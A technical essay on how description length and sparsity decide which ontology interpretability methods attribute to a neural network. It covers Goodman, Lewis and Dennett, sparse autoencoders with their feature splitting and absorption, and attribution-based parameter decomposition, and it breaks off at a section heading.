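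Both languages are defensible. Truth tables have the advantage of giving all rules with the same number of inputs the same description length, but this means that regularities within a rule don't shorten its description. The 16 bits for D2 would be the same if its outputs came from coin tosses. With 20 inputs instead of four, a table for the last variable would take 1,048,576 bits, though a short program in any general-purpose language could check whether the number of 1s is even. The parity language captures this regularity but cannot express an AND gate.

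Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness with a refined version of MDL that compares families of hypotheses and penalises each family for its flexibility. The penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the family. His example compares Stevens's and Fechner's laws, which both relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems and each have two adjustable parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of trials because it can fit more patterns, so refined MDL penalises it more.

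We can apply the same idea to the circuits by keeping the wiring of each and allowing any rule at each variable. The wiring of M can produce only 520 different functions of the four inputs, because all information about each pair of inputs has to pass through a single bit. The wiring of M* can produce all 65,536. The penalties are about 9 bits and 16 bits, so M has the smaller penalty, and we didn't have to choose a code for individual gates. But the result depends on which family of rules we allow, so that choice replaces the choice of language. If we allow only parity gates and their negations, each wiring can produce just two functions, and the penalties are equal.

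### Grue and natural properties

Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

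Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a date to define "grue". But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The inner variables of the circuits can be defined in terms of each other in the same way. The circuits are harder to separate, however, because no future output will distinguish M from M*, whereas examining emeralds after the date could show that "grue" was the wrong word to use.

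Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, those that people have long used in successful predictions. Entrenchment may be a good guide to predicting the color of emeralds, but it is a poor guide to a network's ontology. For example, "black" and "white" are the entrenched terms for Othello discs, but "mine" and "yours" were much easier to read from OthelloGPT's activations.

David Lewis proposed a standard that does not depend on anyone's habits. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are natural in themselves. Physics aims to discover the most natural ones, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. He also pointed out that without some such restriction, any theory can be made very simple. We can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where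 the theory is true, and the whole theory then shrinks to "everything is F", much as a long program shrinks in a language designed for it.

For a network, the basic vocabulary might consist of its weights and activations. If a device stores B1 and B2 in separate neurons, we can define B2 with one neuron, whereas D2 needs two neurons and an XNOR. M is then the more natural account, and the reverse would hold for a device that stored D1 and D2. We want the answer to depend on the device in this way. This vocabulary is less useful for trained networks, which spread their variables over many neurons. Every candidate then has a long definition, and to compare the lengths we must again decide which operations are basic. For example, if any rotation of the neurons counts as one step, directions in activation space become nearly as natural as neurons.

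Geiger and colleagues mention naturalness as a way to exclude contrived alignments, but point out that it would need support from something other than manipulation and control, which contrived alignments also provide. They look for that support in prediction. If an algorithm's variables correspond to things native to how the system works, the algorithm should also predict the system's behaviour on new kinds of input. We can test this, but only with data that the rival accounts do not already fit equally well.

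### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses compression as a test of whether a pattern is real. His examples are pictures of 900 black or white dots, produced by printing five black bars and adding various amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. For a picture with little noise, it takes fewer bits to write "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves no bits, so by this criterion they are no longer a real pattern.

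Dennett anticipated that someone might try to cheat by naming each picture with a single letter. A general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, so the longest names take 900 bits and naming saves nothing overall. But a general system can still favour one picture. If the single bit 0 stands for that picture, and every other picture is described by a 1 followed by its 900 dots, the favourite takes one bit and the others take only one bit more than before. Counting a parity gate as one unit at any width is a milder form of the same favouritism.

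The circuits' behaviour on the 16 possible inputs takes 16 bits to list. Written in truth tables, M takes 12 bits and M* takes 22, so M describes a real pattern in the behaviour and M* does not. If we also record the device's two inner bits on each input, the list grows to 48 bits, and both circuits compress it. Oddly, M* then counts as a real pattern because we wrote down more about the device, although the device has not changed.

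Dennett accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, so Dennett counts both patterns as real. He extends this to beliefs with the example of a woman, Ella. Two interpretations of her might both predict her behaviour well over many years and still disagree about whether she intends to kill herself, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. In a footnote, he considers two people who interpret one machine as different Turing machines and therefore disagree about when it makes an error, and he writes that the question of which machine it really is "has no answer".

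When the child answers wrongly and both the shapes and the faces match, Dennett would likewise say that there is no fact about whether the child misjudged the faces. This position is consistent, but it means that compression cannot settle the choice between M and M*. Compression separates accounts that predict well from those that don't, such as astrology, Dennett's own example.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist criterion. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern, rather than whether the pattern compresses the data. A system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation. This rules out Putnam's rock and the unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, because both need a separate entry for each case. When there are many cases, the difference in program length is far larger than any constant that a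 change of language could plausibly add. But readings B2 and D2, the pair of accounts that made us look for a criterion, differ by about one gate, so the criterion has trouble choosing between them.

### Description length for explanations

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies MDL directly to interpretability and states the dependence on language as an assumption. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function that each box computes. An interpretation gives each box an explanation that people can understand. The explanation must agree with the box's function, so nobody can label a box just from its position in the diagram.

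They treat the model's function as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis:

L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function | explanation).

The first term on the right measures complexity. The second measures faithfulness, as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. Ordinary MDL would minimise the sum. Because researchers have the network's exact weights and no noise, Gauderis and colleagues instead set an error tolerance and look for the least complex explanation within it. They also require the explanation of each box to be faithful enough to reconstruct the box's function to within the tolerance, so a label such as "a mathematical function" fails. The user chooses how to measure the error and on which inputs, and may include interventions.

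Nobody can directly measure the length of an explanation in a reader's head, so the framework uses a substitute with two parts. *Representation complexity*, R, is the description length of the diagram plus that of the function in each box. *Interpretation complexity*, T, is the description length of the translation of those functions into human terms. Gauderis and colleagues prove that R + T is at least the length of the shortest description of the explanation. This holds because anyone who has the diagram, the functions and the translation can work out the explanation from them.

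Researchers can then try to reorganise a model into a diagram with a lower R while keeping its function the same. Under the parsimony criterion, this is worthwhile if the total is no higher than before, which happens exactly when R falls by at least as much as any rise in T. This follows almost immediately from the definition of the total. The total is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so that explanation may be no shorter even if the total falls.

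A stronger guarantee requires assuming that, under the code used to calculate R, a model whose representation is at least as short as another's is also at least as easy to interpret. Then a reorganisation that lowers R never raises the total. Gauderis and colleagues motivate this assumption with the conjecture that people can understand most of the regularities a capable system exploits, though their proofs don't rely on the conjecture. They suggest building this expectation into the code, for instance by giving sparse or hierarchical models shorter representations.

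The assumption therefore determines how the models rank, as the choice of language did before. M and M* rank in opposite orders under truth tables and parity gates, and at most one of these rankings can match how easy a given reader finds each model. Most readers would probably prefer M, because "the two faces have the same expression" is easier to grasp than "either both pairs match or neither does". That is a good reason to explain the device with M, but it would be just as good if the device had a separate wire for D2. The framework can guard against this by requiring each original part to match its replacement. Gauderis and colleagues note that such a strict requirement would exclude regularities that span several parts, and that some current methods require only the overall behaviour to match. Under the weaker requirement, M is an acceptable replacement for M*.

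Their worked example shows that the result of a comparison can sometimes stay the same when the code changes. A small classifier identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Colour and animal parts entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
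| Colour and animal parts separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The separate version has fewer weights, boxes and wires than the entangled one, so it is shorter whatever positive bit lengths we assign to them. Its advantage over the single block depends on the bit lengths chosen. If encoding a box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single block would take 2,288 bits and the separate version 2,320. Trying several bit lengths is an easy way to test any claim that one decomposition is simpler than another.

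### Training networks to be short

Besides comparing accounts of a finished system, MDL can serve as a training goal, which lets us test whether short descriptions go with better performance on new data. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares MDL with the two standard penalties that discourage a network from fitting accidents of its training data. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, the L2 penalty adds up their squares, and the MDL penalty counts the bits needed to write down the network's units, connections and weights. L1 and L2 don't measure information directly, since a small weight with many decimal places can hold a lot of it.

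The networks had to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages, including nested brackets, sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English. For each language, Abudy and colleagues began with a network that already matched the true probabilities and checked whether further training preserved it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot optimise the MDL penalty, so they used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks.

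| Penalty | Gap from the best possible test score, across the six languages |
|---|---|
| MDL | −0.4% to 2.0% |
| L1 | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| L2 | 1.4% to 21.3% |
| None, with a limit on size | 0.6% to 39.4% |

When the search could change only the weights and not the architecture, MDL still did best overall, but the methods were almost indistinguishable on the two simplest languages. All the tasks were small, so the results may not carry over to large networks.

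MDL did not always keep the perfect solution, because with limited data the shortest description can leave out part of the true rule. For strings with two kinds of brackets, it replaced a network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. The new network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so the two-part score clearly improved, but its test score was 2% worse than the best possible. For the fragment of English, MDL cut the network from 870 bits to 414, but the shorter network gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur.

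These experiments support a preference for short networks in training. They would support preferring short accounts of existing networks only if we also knew that ordinary training produces networks with short descriptions. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn and generalise in line with compression principles. The gradient-descent runs by Abudy and colleagues seem to be evidence against this. Training that started from a perfect network, whose weights took 274 bits, and used L1, L2 or no penalty produced networks of more than 5,500 bits, with test scores within 0.5% of the best possible.

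Much of that growth probably comes from how the weights are encoded. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 1,117/50,000 takes more bits than 1/10. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to every weight, and changing a weight from 2 to 2.0013 makes its fraction much longer while hardly affecting what the network does. An encoding that rounded the weights to the precision the task requires might show very little growth.

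## Sparse activations

Researchers who decompose a network's activations usually prefer the decomposition with the fewest parts active on each input, and rarely count the bits in a whole account. A decomposition has activation sparsity if only a few of its parts are active on any one input. Its sparsity depends partly on which inputs the network receives, so changing the inputs can reverse the ranking of M and M* even though the device stays the same.

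### Superposition

A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to represent far more features than they have neurons. Many researchers think the models do this by representing features as directions that are only almost at right angles. This arrangement, called *superposition*, would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

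Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy network in 2022 that shows the effect. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case. The network is trained to recover a list of features after passing it through a layer with fewer neurons than features. If few features are present at a time, training often arranges the features' directions in that layer like the corners of a regular polygon.

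Suppose five features share two neurons, with directions 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1. The readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only feature 1 is left. But when features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, their readings fall to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.62. The same procedure then removes features 1 and 3 and leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

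### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each number in f is the strength of one entry in a dictionary, and the matching column of W_dec is that entry's direction. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries can be inactive on a given input. Researchers usually call the entries "latents" or "features".

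Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a larger error. Some versions drop the penalty and keep the k strongest entries on each input.

Researchers have to choose the number of dictionary entries before training, and they can't use the reconstruction error to decide where to stop. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. The error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active entries rose only from 35 to 44.

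The penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder amounts to an assumption that the world consists of many parts that are mostly absent and that occur independently of one another. If each feature is present with the same small probability, whatever other features are present, then the most probable account of an activation is the one that minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active feature. The penalty is larger if features are rarer. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in which each feature may occupy several dimensions. Many real features are not independent, since every bird, for example, is an animal.

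### What sparsity selects in the two circuits

In the task with shapes and faces, suppose B1 and B2 are each 1 on half of the trials and have the same value on nine trials in ten. In M*, D1 is the same as B1, and D2 is 1 when B1 and B2 agree, so D2 is 1 on nine trials in ten. If we count the rarer value of each variable as active, M has an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 active variables per input, and M* has 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

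We can also count bits. A variable that is active with probability p takes at least

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input on average, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits for p = 0.1. The table compares these data with another set, in which each pair matches on nine trials in ten independently of the other.

| Data | Active variables, M | Active variables, M* | Bits, M | Bits, M* |
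|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 is 1 half the time, and B2 usually equals it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Each pair usually matches, independently | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

Sparsity favors M* on the original data, although M has the shorter description in truth tables (12 bits against 22). It favors M on the other data, even though the device is the same, so the result depends on the data as well as the mechanism.

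The bit counts differ only because we code each variable separately. If the code for B2 can depend on the value of B1, M also takes 1.47 bits on the original data, since the state of either circuit determines the state of the other.

A real sparse autoencoder might recover neither circuit. Suppose the device stores B1 and B2 on two axes. An autoencoder, like a linear alignment map, can then find B1 and B2 but not D1 and D2. If its dictionary has room for a third entry, it could instead use "both pairs match", "only the shapes match" and "only the faces match". On average, 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55 of these entries are active per input, so sparsity favours this third ontology over the other two.

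Training on features that occur together generally produces combinations of this sort. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) trained a three-entry autoencoder on data with four known concepts, each present 20% of the time. The entries started close to single concepts and drifted towards mixtures during training, because mixtures gave a smaller error. Mencattini and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of autoencoders, that whenever the best dictionary of a given sparsity contains mixtures, a dictionary of single concepts needs more active entries to do as well. The number of extra entries depends on how often the concepts occur together.

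### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower entries often replace one entry for a broad feature, which is called *feature splitting*. In one well-known case, an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Such a split may add a useful distinction, or it may only reduce the number of active entries.

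Leask and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active entries per object, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty favours the nine combinations once the dictionary has room for them. No single entry then represents "blue", even if later layers of the network use colour alone.

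Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that as the dictionary grows, the best solution keeps splitting features into finer ones until every distinct direction in the data has its own entry. We can't infer from splitting that the network lacks the broader feature, since the training objective produces splits even when the network has it.

### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. An entry seems to stand for a general feature, but it stays inactive on some inputs that have the feature because a more specific entry activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term and explained why sparsity causes absorption.

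Suppose 25% of words start with S, including the word "short", which makes up 5% of all words. (The 5% is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.) One entry can represent "starts with S" and another "short", with both active on the word "short". Alternatively, the direction for "short" can include the direction for "starts with S", so the general entry can stay inactive on that word.

| Input | Share of inputs | Strengths without absorption | Strengths with absorption |
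|---|---|---|---|
| Another word that starts with S | 0.20 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 0.05 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with absorption. The combined direction in this example is longer than the others. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1, which raises the strength of the "short" entry from 1 to 1.41. The average is then about 0.27, still lower than without absorption.

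Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an autoencoder on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the entry for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present. If the general feature varied in strength, absorption was only partial, and in a typical case its entry had a strength of 0.22 when it should have had 1. Dorrell proves more generally that, under the standard objective, no entry in an optimal dictionary is active only on inputs where some other entry is also active. A dictionary in which "starts with S" is active whenever "short" is active therefore cannot be optimal, even if it describes the network accurately.

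Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best entry in published autoencoders for the same model. No autoencoder matched the probes. Some gap is expected because only the probes learned from labelled examples, but one entry shows that absorption also contributed.

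This entry seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. An entry for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as the first entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" entry to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had almost no effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction.

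Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which a single entry takes over completely. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" entry would wrongly conclude that the network fails to register the first letter of "short".

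### Stitching and meta-autoencoders

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

To test completeness, they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the entry duplicates something already there and has to replace it instead. They sorted entries by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller dictionary, which mostly predicts whether the error will fall or rise. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary,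 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 entries reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check that these breakdowns were informative, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked which of five entries the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

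The stitching result is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence against atomicity is weaker. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of each entry was left over. It also relies on the same sparsity assumption as the dictionary it is meant to test. A network could use one direction for Einstein that happens to resemble its directions for scientists and for Germany. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units by either method. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but it leaves open which ontology to attribute to the network.

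### Description length instead of sparsity

If the penalty always favours fewer active entries, an obvious remedy is to charge for the size of the dictionary as well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do this with MDL. They imagine sending a network's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each input, the sender must say which entries are active and how strong they are. With L₀ active entries out of D, and B bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

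L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits. A larger dictionary can reduce L₀, but each active entry then takes more bits to identify.

An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one active entry at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is much closer to the autoencoder's total but still higher. The autoencoder also loses 7% of the variance, while the alternatives lose none.

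Their method, MDL-SAE, is a way of choosing among finished autoencoders:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train autoencoders of different sizes and sparsities that meet it.
3. Round the strengths as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Add up the bits needed for each entry, and choose the autoencoder with the lowest total.

On images of handwritten digits, this method selected a dictionary of intermediate size whose entries looked like pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries had entries for small fragments of digits, while entries in larger ones resembled whole digits from the data. The result is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe handwriting, but it comes from one simple dataset.

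The method also gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile. The device that stores B1 and B2 on two axes can be described with two entries, one for each variable, or with three, for "both", "only the shapes" and "only the faces". If the two comparisons are unrelated and each pair matches half the time, the three entries are active less often (0.75 times per input against 1.0) but take more bits (2.43 against 2), so the split is better by sparsity but worse by description length. If B2 equals B1 nine times in ten, the three entries take only 1.57 bits against 2, and the split is better by both measures.

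However, MDL does not remove every unwanted split. For the coloured shapes, if all nine combinations are equally common, the nine combined entries take 4.5 bits per object and the six separate ones take 5.5. The separate entries take more bits because Ayonrinde and colleagues code each entry independently, so the code for a red object must also include that it is neither green nor blue. They code entries this way because people should be able to understand each one without considering the others.

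Whether absorption shortens the description also depends on the code. With the proportions used above for "starts with S" and "short", the ordinary version takes 1.10 bits per word and the absorbed version 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which mentions a specific feature only when the general one is present. This code takes 0.99 bits per word and keeps "starts with S" active on every word that starts with S. The hierarchy therefore gives the shortest description only if we choose a code that can express hierarchies, much as M* has a shorter description than M only in a language with parity gates.

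Later methods penalize the dictionary in other ways. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for every entry that is used at all, which can be read as the number of bits needed to introduce that entry. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) presents an earlier version of the idea, which reconstructed small photographs more accurately than the usual penalty did and used fewer entries.

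### Features with more than one dimension

Splitting also occurs because an entry has only one direction, while some features seem to need several. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at different angles. Angles form a circle, which no single direction can represent, so ordinary autoencoders use a separate entry for each small range of angles. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when the reconstruction has to be accurate and a feature has more dimensions than the number of entries allowed to be active together.

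Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks and count active blocks. A single block recovered the whole circle of angles in InceptionV1. They compared dictionaries of blocks with dictionaries of single directions by description length, including the bits for the remaining error and for the dictionary itself. Blocks save bits mainly because specifying which ones are active takes less information. For instance, picking out 10 blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while picking out 30 separate directions from 3,000 takes about 239. For DINOv3, a recent image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions worked best.

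Here, description length changed what kind of part researchers look for, as well as how many. But researchers can only compare the kinds they think to include, and the comparison still ranks those kinds by how well they compress activations.

### Which entries survive in larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for true features. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list. It proves that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries, and that any dictionary shorter than the list needs at least 2K active entries for some activations.

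The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where nine combined entries halved the number of active entries. It assumes that every combination of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths, but no object is both red all over and green all over. Varying strengths matter because an entry for "blue square" has only one strength, so it can't describe a shape that is clearly square but only faintly blue.

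Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will still recover the most common features if it allows a suitable number of active entries and any two features sometimes occur apart. A similar result holds for general and specific features. Many entries should therefore remain as dictionaries grow, and broad features lost to splitting should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger one. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is rather lenient, since "blue" and "blue square" would have a similarity of 0.71 if colour and shape were equally strong and at right angles. They also compared how the entries' strengths varied across inputs, which would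 distinguish "blue" from "blue square". By this measure, 60% of entries in one model and 66% in the other still had matches throughout.

Some broad features also returned as predicted. The entry for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries could have as many active entries as the largest, so at least some splitting seems to result from demanding too much sparsity. Chanin and colleagues had found that changing the size and sparsity was not enough to remove absorption, though they used different models and smaller dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to encourage consistency across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption than the other methods it tested that rebuild activations accurately.

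These results are consistent with the stitching experiments. Leask and colleagues showed that larger dictionaries add entries, and Peng and colleagues showed that most of the old entries remain. Together, the findings suggest a stable core of common features and a long tail that depends on dictionary size.

The core also depends on the data. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of directions matched, so many entries found in one collection were missing from another. The match was still far higher than for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, where the median was 1%. Dorrell found a related limit in existing autoencoders. They met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but failed them more often as the data became less similar to it.

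Even a perfectly stable entry describes only the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that decomposing the weights produces less splitting than comparable methods based on activations.

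## Short descriptions of the weights

A network's weights produce its activations, so looking for short descriptions of the weights may bring us closer to the mechanism than looking for short descriptions of the activations. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into pieces that add up to the originals, chosen so that the network needs only a few simple pieces for each input. A very short decomposition can still be unrelated to how the network works, so recent methods add a requirement that has little to do with simplicity.

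### Components that add up to the network

All of a network's weights, written in one long list, form a vector. A *parameter component* is another vector of the same length, and a set of components is a decomposition if they add up to the network's weight vector. A weight of 0.9, for example, might consist of 0.7 from one component, 0.2 from another and nothing from the rest. Components can therefore share neurons and extend over several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they still form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

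A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues add two conditions. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be simple, as measured by its rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input activations and produces output along a single direction. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, but not fewer.

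In the hand-built network, the two neurons that compare x1 with x2 have a weight matrix of rank one. Its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it passes the difference x1 − x2 to one neuron and the negative of that difference to the other. The network needs this component only when the inputs differ, because when they match, the difference is zero and we can delete the matrix without changing anything.

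### The cost of an active component

Braun and colleagues derive their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from description length. Suppose there are C components, and we want to record how strongly each one affects the output on a given input, with α bits of precision. Listing only the active components is shorter, as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Each active component then takes log₂ C bits to identify and α bits for its strength. With C = 1024 and α = 8, three active components take 3 × (10 + 8) = 54 bits.

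This assumes that every component has rank one. A component of rank r amounts to r rank-one matrices that always act together, so it needs one index but r strengths. The description length for an input x is therefore

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P)),

where the sum runs over the components P that are active on x, and rank(P) is the component's total rank across all the network's weight matrices. The first term rewards using few components, and the second rewards using simple ones. The formula leaves out the bits needed to write down the components themselves, which a complete two-part code would include.

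The formula also determines when two rank-one parts should count as one component of rank two.

| On this input | Cost if separate | Cost if merged | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are active | 2 log₂ C + 2α | log₂ C + 2α | saves log₂ C |
| Exactly one is active | log₂ C + α | log₂ C + 2α | adds α |
| Neither is active | 0 | 0 | none |

If we ignore the small change in C, merging shortens the average description when

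P(both active) · log₂ C > P(exactly one active) · α.

With C = 1024 and α = 8, the first probability must be more than 0.8 times the second. If the two parts are active equally often, each must be active on more than about 62% of the inputs where the other is.

The value of α therefore determines how finely the network is decomposed. If α is zero, merging never lengthens the description, and the shortest description treats the whole network as a single component. As α grows, fewer pairs meet the condition for merging, and in the limit every component has rank one. Nothing in the network indicates which value is right. The threshold also depends on the number of other components. With a million of them, log₂ C is about 20 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so two mechanisms may count as one in a large network and as two in a small one.

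The result also depends on the data, as it did for sparse activations. Suppose a network with 1,024 components has one rank-one component for comparing the shapes and another for comparing the faces, and needs each only when its pair does not match. If each pair matches half the time and the two comparisons agree on nine trials in ten, both components are active on 45% of trials and exactly one is active on 10%. The ratio is 4.5, so they merge. If the weights are the same but each pair matches on nine trials in ten, independently of the other, the figures are 1% and 18%, and the components stay separate. The merged component is active whenever at least one pair fails to match, and neither M nor M* has a variable for that.

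### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Gradient descent can't minimise L(x) directly, because ranks and numbers of components change in whole steps. Braun and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output on an input.
2. Keep the k components with the largest estimated effects, and train them to reproduce the network's output by themselves.
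3. Penalise a smooth substitute for the rank of those components.
4. Train all the components together to add up to the network's weights.

APD was tested on small networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. One was the toy network that represents five features with two neurons. Its weight matrix has five columns, and the network needs each column only when the corresponding feature is present, so the columns are the natural components. APD found all five, with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could have found at most two components, because the matrix has rank two.

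Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input feature. APD found a component for each function, even though every neuron contributed to several functions. Braun and colleagues then deleted half of the components at random. The output hardly changed if they kept the components for the features present in the input, but it became much worse if they deleted those too. The method also worked, with more mistakes, when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

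However, APD was hard to use. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component, and the researcher has to choose k in advance. In the network with 100 functions, about one feature was present at a time. Keeping an average of 1.28 components per input split some functions across several components, while keeping only one led to more components that each handled two functions.

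### Learning which parts an input needs

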